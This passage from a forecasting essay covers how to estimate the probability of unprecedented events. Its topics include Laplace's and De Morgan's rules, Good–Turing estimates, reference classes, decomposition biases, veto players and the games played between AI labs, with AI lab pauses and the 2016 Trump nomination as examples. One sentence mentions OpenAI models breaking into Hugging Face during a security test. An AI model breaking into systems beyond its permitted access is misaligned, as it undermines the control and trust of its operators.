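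The 0.9% comes almost entirely from the assumed *f*. An *f* of 1% means that before looking at the record, the forecaster gave a pause a 1% chance each year, or even odds of happening within 99 years. Ten years without a pause only reduce the 1% to 0.9%. An *f* of 5% would have given 3.3%, so the main question is which past cases should determine *f*. With one imaginary event and ten trials without a pause, no choice of *f* can produce a figure above 1/11, or about 9%, so anyone who believes the 27% has to reject part of the record. A forecaster could also average several of these answers, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

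### Surprises that nobody listed

These calculations assume that the forecaster has already named the event, but the result also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities. Laplace's version of his rule for *t* possible outcomes gives a chance of 1/(*N* + *t*) to an outcome that has not appeared in *N* trials. With two outcomes, "pause" and "no pause", the chance of a pause after ten years without one is 1/12, or 8%. Now suppose the forecaster divides pauses into three kinds: those that follow an incident, those that rivals agree on and those that a laboratory makes as a precaution. With four outcomes, each kind of pause gets 1/14, so the total chance of a pause rises to 3/14, or 21%, without any new evidence.

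The list will usually be incomplete as well. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) gives the example of an explorer recording the animals in unfamiliar country. She may expect black crows, but a giant panda could surprise her. She can't assign a probability in advance to a species she has never thought of, but she can assign one to meeting *some* new species.

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for this in 1838. If the explorer knew of *t* species beforehand and has since made *N* sightings, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species new to her is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains *t* balls of different colours and one black ball. After each draw, a coloured ball goes back with another of the same colour, while the black ball goes back with a ball of an entirely new colour. The urn gains a ball with every draw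 but never a second black one, so a new colour becomes less likely but never impossible. De Morgan gave little justification for his rule, but Zabell used mathematics from the 1970s to show that it follows from a natural way of expressing ignorance about how common the species are.

De Morgan's rule ignores how varied the sightings have been. While breaking codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing realised that this variety is informative, and his statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published work on the idea afterwards. What statisticians now call the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at

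(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

The reason is that each past observation can be tested by whether it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Only observations of kinds that appear once pass this test. One of Zabell's examples is the sequence 5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1, 2, where each number stands for a species. Species 3 and 6 appear once in ten observations, so the estimate is 20%. With no species known beforehand, De Morgan's rule gives 1/11, or 9%.

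Suppose a log of 40 safety incidents at AI companies contains 12 that are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 30%, even if each new kind anyone could name is very unlikely. This estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the incidents, because narrower categories produce more that appear only once. Similarly, if a forecaster lists 30 independent events and gives each a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 26%, before allowing for anything missing from the list.

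The question about laboratory pauses doesn't specify a trigger, so a pause for any safety reason would count. A forecaster listing possible triggers in January 2026 would probably not have included OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face during a security test. The estimate should therefore be higher than the total for the listed triggers. Someone forecasting a pause caused by a particular sort of incident should not add anything for unlisted triggers.

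### When the hazard rate changes

Every formula for the pause question assumes that the chance is the same in every period. Davidson calls this assumption unrealistic for AGI, and it is at least as doubtful for laboratories' decisions. The most relevant historical tests come from mathematics, which has records of when problems were posed and solved.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a list of conjectures compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share still unsolved fell along an exponential curve, with half of the conjectures solved after 117 years, which matches a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. Laplace's rule fit poorly because it gives a conjecture that has been open for 20 years a 4.5% chance of being solved in the next year, more than seven times the rate on Bergal's curve, and one open for 400 years a 0.25% chance, less than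 half that rate. Under the rule, a long wait is evidence of difficulty, but on the fitted curve old conjectures were as likely to be solved as young ones. Bergal warns that the data may be biased, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a more direct test in *Measure is unceasing* (2023). He listed 206 unsolved conjectures and the years they were posed, then used Laplace's rule to predict how many would be solved. The 90% ranges were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. Bergal's curve would predict only about four in the first three years, so the number actually solved could in principle favour one prediction over the other. The test is weakened by the ranges' assumption that conjectures are solved independently, since a single new method can solve many at once.

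AI became such a method. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a website that tracks more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, two young enthusiasts used a public OpenAI model to solve one of them. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dated from 1946. At the start of 2026, the continuous formula would have given that conjecture a 1/81 (about 1.2%) chance of being settled within a year. The 80-year record was accurate, but it measured how hard the problem was for human mathematicians.

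Laboratories' circumstances were changing just as quickly, as their models became more capable and governments took more interest. A forecaster can adjust for this by weighting past years according to how risky they were. If the hazard rate of a pause doubles every year, 2025 counts as half a year at 2026's level of risk, 2024 as a quarter and so on, and the whole record since 2015 adds up to about one year. The continuous formula then gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the hazard rate grows by 25% a year, the record counts as 3.6 years and the probability is 22%. Davidson made a similar adjustment when he measured trials by the computing power used in AI instead of by calendar years, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. If political hostility to pauses were growing, past years would count for more and the probability would fall. The forecaster can't choose between these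 adjustments from the record alone, because it contains no pauses.

The philosopher Karl Popper identified a more general limit, which Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, explain with swans. One theory is that all swans are white, and another is that swans are white in Raleigh, North Carolina, and black everywhere else. Someone who looks only at swans in Raleigh will never find evidence that favours either theory. If two theories both predict the observations with certainty, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

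Forecasts of a pause had the same problem. One theory was that laboratories never pause. Another was that they pause once a model reaches a level of danger they have defined in advance, as OpenAI had promised to do. As long as no model had reached that level, both theories predicted no pauses. A forecaster who thought in 2015 that the first theory was three times as likely as the second should still have thought so in 2025, if the record was their only evidence. But if a model was likely to reach that level in 2026, the theories implied very different forecasts for that year. To choose between the theories, a forecaster needed other evidence, such as whether companies in other industries had kept similar promises.

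## Which past cases should set the starting probability?

A forecaster who looks outside AI for evidence has to decide which kinds of company to compare an AI laboratory with. A laboratory is a software company, a maker of a possibly dangerous product and a firm racing its rivals. These kinds of company have presumably halted projects at different rates, so the starting probability depends on which kind the forecaster chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

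The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. Beck's Metaculus essay *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes his remark that every thing or event has "an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to any number of classes. In an example Venn gave with made-up figures, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite answers about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. The useful figure would be the one for English people with tuberculosis, but perhaps nobody has collected it.

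Venn noticed that a more specific class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed handling this trade-off by using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Life insurers do roughly this, dividing people by age, sex and smoking and stopping when the groups become too small.

The rule gives little help when the narrowest class contains no past cases. Manheim (2020) illustrates this in *Multitudinous outside views* with the chance that the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un stays alive. One class is 37-year-old men in North Korea, where male life expectancy is 68. Another is the men in his close family, who died at 46, 70 and 82. Dictators seem more relevant, and dictators of small countries more relevant still. Manheim's final class, dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his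 nuclear programme, has "no other members".

Under Reichenbach's rule, the forecaster would return to the last class with enough members, but which class that is depends on the order in which they added the details. Someone who began with age and nationality would return to North Korean men, and someone who began with Kim's job would return to dictators. Neither class contains the other, so neither is the narrowest.

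In "The reference class problem is your problem too" (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not just for frequentism, which defines probability by classes. A follower of Ramsey or de Finetti may hold any coherent degree of belief in a pause, but if she wants past cases to inform it, she has to choose the cases. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief leaves open which facts ought to constrain them. Hájek suggested treating all probabilities as conditional, such as 10% *given that* the company makes software. Figures based on different classes then don't contradict each other, but a forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

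Choosing a reference class is easier with large amounts of data. An insurer with a million policies can check which groupings best predicted last year's claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. Forecasters of first-time events are usually predicting a single case.

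### The outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a curriculum on decision-making for Israeli schools. About a year into the work, he asked each team member to write down how long the rest would take. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, recount that the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's, and the team took another eight years to finish.

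Kahneman and Lovallo call an estimate an inside view if it starts from the plan, the likely obstacles and the progress so far. For an outside view, the forecaster starts from the results of similar cases and then judges where the present case falls among them.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Consultants applied it in 2004 to a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

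1. Choose a class of finished projects that is broad enough to provide statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. The consultants used rail projects.
2. Work out how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate, and put the results in order. Half of the rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and adjust the new estimate to match. The basic estimate for the tram was £255 million, which the promoters had already raised to £320 million to allow for surprises. Adding 40% to the basic estimate gave £357 million, with an even chance of overspending. Adding 57% gave £400 million, with a one in five chance.

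British planners also used the method for London's Crossrail railway. Collins notes in *The outside view* that the simplest version uses the average result in the class as the forecast, with no further calculation.

There is good evidence that project estimates need this kind of correction. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues reported on 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than planned, and rail projects had overrun by 45% on average. Batselier and Vanhoucke tested the method more directly in 2016 and found that it predicted the cost and duration of real projects better than two standard techniques. Edinburgh's tram line is a less encouraging case. It opened in 2014 at a cost of about £776 million, far more than the 2004 forecast, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the routes differed.

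The method works for railways because planners have dozens of finished projects to compare, and they broadly agree about what counts as a railway and how to measure an overrun. First-time political decisions lack most of these advantages. To forecast government control of an AI company, a forecaster might look at wartime seizures, bank rescues or weapons programmes. Each of these classes is small, and people who disagree about the forecast will probably also disagree about which class to use.

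Deliberate decisions also differ from traits in a population. Beck points out that if 5% of a population has red hair, a randomly chosen member has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past 50 years, 5% might be a sensible starting probability for a test next year, but it would not be the "inherent" chance of one, because the country's leaders make that decision for political reasons.

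### The dispute among forecasters

Many forecasters still think they can always find a comparison class and should start from one. The best argument for this is Kahneman and Lovallo's observation that people are too quick to see their own problem as unique. Beck describes an earlier experiment in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some participants that a set of personality descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants used these proportions correctly when they judged the chance that a randomly chosen person was an engineer. But when they read a description, they largely ignored the proportions and judged by how much the person sounded like an engineer.

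Beck adds that a base rate reflects causes that nobody has identified. The curriculum expert didn't need to know why other teams had taken so long. Beck also cites evidence from forecasting tournaments that people who use base rates tend to be more accurate, although this correlation may arise because careful forecasters do many things well. Stating a comparison openly also lets other people criticise it. Someone who calls a pause unprecedented, and therefore unlikely, is probably relying on an unstated comparison with companies that put revenue first.

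On the other side, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposes that people stop using the phrase. He is replying to the claim that people have to rely on the outside view to forecast an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid rise in AI capabilities) because nobody has seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to study. He lists very different things he had heard people call an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He roughly estimates that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he worries that people find the other 80% credible because of research that tested something else. Someone who says "on the outside view, a pause is unlikely" may have counted past cases, or may only think the idea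 sounds odd.

Manheim's objection applies even when people actually count past cases. He argues that a forecaster's model of the world determines which cases look similar, so choosing the class already requires the judgment it was supposed to replace. When he wrote, Tesla's shares cost about $1,800. For 90% of the previous year they had cost between $200 and $1,000, which was plainly no guide to the next six months. Shares that had risen ninefold in a year were a better match, but there were few of them and they had little in common with Tesla. Manheim instead used the price of options, contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move. He explained in a comment that a forecaster with a good model also knows which statistic to collect. If share prices move roughly at random, the useful statistic is how much they vary, and the exact choice of comparable companies matters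 much less.

A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give them up. The reviewer had often made better predictions by remembering to take the outside view, and suggested that people say which kind of outside view they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his original proposal.

Some reference class can always be found, but that is a weak claim, and Knight had already accepted it in 1921. Kokotajlo and Manheim are also right that a frequency from a disputed class deserves less trust than one from a database of railways. A practical test is to ask how far the estimate would move if an informed opponent chose the class. If it would move from 5% to 50%, rather than by a few percentage points, the estimate depends more on the choice of class than on the count of past cases.

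Beck gives an example where both reference classes failed. Early in the pandemic, someone wondering whether annual US inflation would exceed 5% could have noted that it had done so in 15 of the last 73 years, or in none of the last 30. Those base rates put the probability between 0% and about 20%, and inflation then rose sharply. Beck admits that he stayed too close to the base rate, and he advises forecasters to depart from it when the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. This is good advice, but forecasters need the kind of model that Manheim describes to know which conditions matter.

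### A count that other people can check

A forecaster can't remove judgment from the choice of class, but she can make it visible. One way is to work in this order:

1. Write down the question, with its deadline and resolution criteria, before looking for precedents.
2. Write down several classes, with a reason for each, before counting any of them. Someone who sees the counts first can keep the class that gives the answer they expected.
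3. In each class, include the cases where someone could have made the decision and didn't.
4. Count the opportunities in units that match the question, such as safety incidents or company-years.
5. Report the result for every class, including the ones that look wrong afterwards.

Cases where nothing happened are the hardest to find. Newspapers report when a company stops production over a safety fault, but rarely when one finds a similar fault and carries on. A forecaster who collects famous halts is choosing cases by how they ended, which researchers call selection on the outcome.

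The invented figures below are for an industry of 60 companies over three years. Three forecasters want to know how often a company stops production after discovering a serious fault.

| Where the forecaster looks | Serious faults found | Followed by a halt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of halts | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| News reports of serious faults | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| The regulator's register of all serious faults | 90 | 10 | 11% |

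The number of halts barely changes from row to row, while the number of faults grows tenfold. The second forecaster's rate is still more than five times too high, even though she looked for companies that carried on, because she found only the six that made the news.

The 11% is a rate per fault, but a forecast for the next year needs a yearly rate. The 60 companies had 90 faults in 180 company-years, an average of one per company every two years. The chance that a given company halts in a given year is therefore about half of 11%, or 6%. Dividing the 10 halts by 180 company-years gives the same result.

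The register could also include too many non-events. If it listed every loose screw, the rate of halts per fault would be close to zero, and we would learn little from it about what companies do when a fault is serious. A reasonable rule is to count a case only if someone with the power to stop had a real reason to consider doing so. People will disagree about which cases qualify, but with a written list they can debate particular cases. The cases should also fit the question's resolution criteria. One of the ten halts never reached the news, so it should not count towards a question that requires a public announcement.

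### Donald Trump and the 2016 nomination

Forecasts of the 2016 Republican presidential nomination show what can happen when the expected answer influences the choice of reference class. Trump entered the race in June 2015 and took the lead in national polls on 20 July. Crystal Ball, an election newsletter, accepted during the campaign that he was the front-runner but called his nomination "Doubtful in the extreme". By September, Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Trump's chance at around 5%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver*. Trump won the nomination, so the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

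Silver's comparison cases included Newt Gingrich and Herman Cain from the 2012 race and George Wallace from the 1960s and 1970s, all of whom did well in early polls and then lost. Fortune (2016) reports that his team also saw Trump as a factional candidate like Pat Buchanan, with a small, devoted base. The team expected such candidates to stall at 20% to 30% of the vote. Because the class contained only losers, its base rate had to be zero. This class is a milder version of the one behind the 3% forecast for the general election.

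A different theory would have put winners in the reference class. Hans Noel, a co-author of *The Party Decides*, which argues that party insiders largely determine the nominee, told Georgetown College (2016) that the book was a response to the political scientist Nelson Polsby. Polsby had argued that the rules introduced in 1972 would favour candidates with narrow factional appeal, such as Jimmy Carter, who became president. His theory therefore treated a strong faction as an advantage, while the theory most forecasters preferred implied that it would not lead to the nomination. *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election* (Gelman and Azari, 2017) attributes the quick dismissal of Trump by Silver and others partly to the book's prestige. Silver told WNYC Studios that he had expected the party's elites to find some way to stop Trump, and that the period from 1980 to 2012 sounds long but includes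 only one election every four years.

Suppose a forecaster had used the procedure above on 31 December 2015 to answer the question "Will Trump win the Republican nomination?" Two analyses from around that date supply most of the counts. *Why Trump* (Mayer, 2015) lists who led the polls in the December before each contested nomination from 1980 to 2012. Sam Wang's analysis for the Princeton Election Consortium lists where nominees from 2000 to 2012 stood in national polls around the turn of the year. The last column below applies Laplace's rule of succession because the classes are small.

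| Class | Won the nomination | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| December poll leaders (Mayer) | 7 of 13 | 53% |
| December leaders with at least 40% support (Mayer) | 7 of 8 | 80% |
| December leaders with 34% or less (Mayer) | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| National leaders around the turn of the year (Wang) | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| Newcomers to politics with substantial support since 1984 (from Mayer's examples) | 0 of 4 | 17% |

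Trump had 36% on that day, in the gap between Mayer's two groups. A cutoff of 35% would have put him with the likely winners, and a cutoff of 37% with the likely losers. Mayer set no cutoff and described Trump's position as an undetermined middle ground.

The other rows involve similar choices. Mayer counts 2008 and 2012 as races that the Republican poll leader lost, because Rudy Giuliani and Newt Gingrich led in December. Wang used slightly later polls, in which the eventual nominees, John McCain and Mitt Romney, were ahead, so he counts both races as successes. The four newcomer cases are Jesse Jackson (twice), Steve Forbes and Herman Cain, none of whom was nominated. Adding Wendell Willkie in 1940 and Dwight Eisenhower in 1952, whom the Republicans nominated under older rules, brings the newcomers' record to two nominations in six cases.

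Wang's main argument also shows how easily a sensible analysis can select on the outcome. He noted that nearly all the nominees had been in the top two in the polls, including five of six in his national figures. But each race has two such candidates, so only five of those 12, or 42%, won the nomination.

The estimates run from 14% to 80%. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends using the simplest classes available or averaging over many. The simplest one here is all December poll leaders, at 53%. The average of the five is 45%, although the classes share many of the same races and a sixth could move the average. Silver's 5% is below all of them. That comparison is a little unfair, because he made the forecast in September, when polls deserved less weight. Trump also faced unusually strong opposition from his own party, which was a good reason to go below the average, but with so few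 past nominations, it could hardly justify a figure as low as 5%.

The result can't show which class was right, because events with a 14% chance do happen. Choosing a better class in January also didn't make anyone a reliable forecaster for the rest of the year. Wang admitted he had been too pessimistic about Trump's chances in July 2015, and concluded in January that Trump was the most likely nominee. Later that year, as Gelman and Azari recall, he gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning the general election.

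## Can a probability be built from the causes of a decision?

When forecasters can't agree on a reference class, they can ask what would lead someone to make the decision. This is structural reasoning, and it usually involves decomposition, which means splitting an event into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Decomposition can account for facts that a count of past cases leaves out, such as who has to sign an order. But it replaces one uncertain number with several, and people make predictable mistakes in estimating them.

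### Adding up the routes

One example is whether the US government will take control of an AI company before 2029. The inputs below are invented to show the arithmetic, so the result is not an alternative to the published forecasts.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI incident before the deadline. If one happens, there is a 30% chance that the government seeks control of a company, and if it does, a 50% chance that it gets control before the deadline. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

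Officials might also act without an incident, perhaps because they fear losing ground to China. If the chance that they act in that case is 5%, this route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.25%. The two routes can't overlap, because a serious incident either happens or doesn't, so the forecaster can add their probabilities to get 8.75%.

A company might also accept government direction in a negotiated partnership, for example in exchange for a very large contract. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, whatever happens on the other routes. Adding the probabilities would now count some cases twice, because a partnership and a forced takeover could both happen. The chance that neither does is (1 − 0.0875) × (1 − 0.10), or 82.1%, so the chance of at least one is 17.9%.

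The table shows how the total changes if the forecaster halves or doubles one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated partnership | 10% | 13.3% | 27.0% |
| Government obtains control after seeking it | 50% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| Government seeks control after an incident | 30% | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| Serious incident | 50% | 15.1% | 23.5% |
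| Government seeks control without an incident | 5% | 17.3% | 19.0% |

The probability of a partnership affects the total most because a partnership would lead to the outcome in one step, while the other inputs are multiplied by further probabilities. It also depends most on the question's wording. Kalshi's contract requires "operational control", and many partnerships would fall short of that. If none of them counted, the total would return to 8.75%. A forecaster would therefore gain more from rereading the resolution criteria than from refining the chance of an incident.

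The total also depends on the assumption that the partnership is independent of the forced routes. It would be 18.75% if the partnership and the forced routes never coincided, and 10% if they overlapped as much as possible.

### Long chains

In August 2015, Nate Silver used a chain of this kind to give Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through, from an early free-for-all to an endgame at the convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By September, he had raised his estimate to around 5%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. According to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, Silver later wrote that he had "made a big mistake" and hadn't just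 been unlucky.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, called this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. A chain is valid only if the probability of each stage assumes that all the earlier ones have happened. He suspected that Silver had instead judged the later stages by how they looked in August 2015. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than seeing one.

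A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose Trump has a 10% chance of passing each stage if party insiders can stop him, and a 90% chance if they can't. If the two possibilities are equally likely, his chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as Silver assumed. But his chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%. Once he has passed four, the insiders almost certainly can't stop him, so his chance of passing the last two is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

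Yudkowsky adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, whereas ten at 95% give 60%. The event may also happen without one of the steps. Arbital's reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Trump, who won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage.

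Yudkowsky's advice never to use such chains seems too strong. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, though the numbers people supply may be wrong. He also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had made a long list of things that could go wrong with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used chains all the time.

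In the government example, the 50% chance of obtaining control applies only if a serious incident has happened and officials have decided to act. The public would then probably be frightened and Congress more cooperative. If the forecaster accounts for these conditions by raising the figure to 70%, the route's probability increases from 7.5% to 10.5%.

### Long lists

Listing many routes tends to push an estimate up. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" an event into its parts generally makes it seem more likely. For example, people may give a higher probability to death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or some other accident than to accidental death, although both describe the same event.

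Professionals are susceptible too. In six studies of injury, child custody and antitrust cases, reported in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002), lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. The detail also affected their decisions, as they found a settlement less attractive when the ways to win were spelled out and more attractive when the ways to lose were.

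Someone forecasting government control could easily think of eight routes to it, including emergency seizure, a rescue of a bankrupt company and a forced merger of rival projects. They might give each route 5% because that feels suitably small. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 34%, which may be far more than they would have said if asked for the overall probability directly.

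*Support Theory* also suggests a remedy. Unpacking the alternative into specific possibilities lowers the judged probability of the event, so the forecaster can list ways the government might respond without taking control, such as compulsory testing, export limits, or buying what it needs. The bias is also weaker when people judge frequencies, so it may help to ask in how many of a hundred similar situations a government would take control.

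However, no fixed discount will correct for the bias. Under the theory, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

### Missing branches

A list can also be too short without anyone noticing. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show how a system can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. One group of students saw a tree with six main causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated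 how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

People who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". The table compares the share they gave that category with the share they should have given it, judging by the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw a shortened tree | Causes removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed |
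|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience but still allowed for only half of what was missing. Their groups were small (the mechanics' benchmark comes from 13 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but didn't adjust fully.

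In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures in general were less likely. This matters more for forecasting, because it suggests that leaving out a route lowers the estimate for the whole event. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* also found that splitting one cause into two made it seem more important, an effect that support theory later predicted.

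The students may have had a partial excuse. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations, one of which was that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. A forecaster who draws her own tree doesn't have that reason to trust it. She could ask someone else to list routes before seeing hers, then check how many of theirs she had missed.

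Long chains and missing branches lower an estimate and long lists raise it, but these three mistakes don't reliably cancel out because nothing makes their effects equal in size. If a forecaster's direct estimate of the total is far from her calculated one, she should find out which input accounts for the difference before averaging the two.

### Who has to agree

Some of the inputs can come from the rules that govern a decision. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before the status quo can change. A new American law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override a presidential veto. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) argues that large changes become harder as veto players grow more numerous, further apart in their views and more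 united internally.

Suppose policy is measured on a scale where 0 is a government that leaves AI companies alone, 2 is current policy and 10 is full nationalisation. The House would ideally choose 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8. Each will accept any policy closer to its ideal than current policy is, so the House accepts anything between 2 and 4, the Senate anything between 2 and 8, and the president anything above 2. A new law can therefore move policy no further than 4.

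Suppose an incident moves the House's ideal from 3 to 6. The House would then accept anything up to 10, but the Senate would accept only up to 8, so the limit rises from 4 to 8. A moderate change of opinion in one chamber has made a drastic law possible. If instead one veto player wanted *less* government involvement than there is now, no law could increase it, however much the others wanted one.

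In this example, removing the president's veto would change nothing, so counting veto players can mislead. Tsebelis (2000) similarly argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that a veto player whose views lie between those of the others adds no further obstacle. He also uses the theory to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed while smaller reforms were later possible.

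The veto players in a decision depend on the legal route it takes. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents controlled parliament, he refused to sign their government's ordinances. They passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. American officials who wanted control of an AI company might instead try to avoid the legislature, for example by using an existing law that lets the president act without a new vote in Congress. The forecaster may therefore need a separate probability for each route, rather than a single figure such as 50% for obtaining control.

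Courts can also intervene, though Tsebelis leaves them out of his basic count. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most US steel mills to prevent a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do this without Congress. By then the seizure had lasted almost eight weeks. A forecast that the government would take control of a steel company by the end of May should probably have counted as correct. A lack of legal power therefore lowers the chance of lasting control more than the chance of a brief attempt.

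Counting veto players is more useful for ruling out policy changes than for predicting them. According to Tsebelis, countries with many veto players *will* have stable policies, while countries with only one *may* have unstable policies. A laboratory's leaders can pause a training run without asking a legislature, so a pause faces fewer obstacles than a takeover, but that doesn't mean they will want to pause.

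### When each laboratory watches the other

A laboratory's leaders may want different things depending on what they expect their rivals to do. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. The signatories said that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

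Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, but a small change in what the laboratories want would make it an assurance game, in which each is willing to slow down if the other does. The table shows both games for two laboratories, A and B. In each pair of numbers, A's comes first, and a higher number means the laboratory prefers that outcome more.

| What the laboratories do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
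|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A slows down, B continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A continues, B slows down | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by continuing whatever B does (4 is better than 3, and 2 is better than 1). The same is true for B, so both continue, although both would prefer to slow down together. In the assurance game, A's best choice is to do whatever B does. If A assigns probability *q* to B slowing down, slowing down is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to A, and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing down is better when *q* is above 50%.

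The forecast differs between the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma that the laboratories play only once, a voluntary slowdown is very unlikely, so the forecast depends mainly on whether a government or a binding agreement will change the payoffs. In an assurance game, a credible announcement or a way of checking on rivals might be enough to produce a slowdown.

More rivals make assurance harder. Suppose a laboratory gains from slowing down only if all its rivals do, and it thinks each has an independent 80% chance of slowing down. With three rivals, the chance that all of them slow down is 51%, just above the threshold at which the laboratory would slow down too. With four, the chance falls to 41%, so the laboratory continues.

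Public statements are weak evidence of which game the laboratories are in. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The call fits either game, because in both the laboratories prefer slowing down together to racing. Better evidence would be what a laboratory did when it was confident that its rivals had already slowed down.

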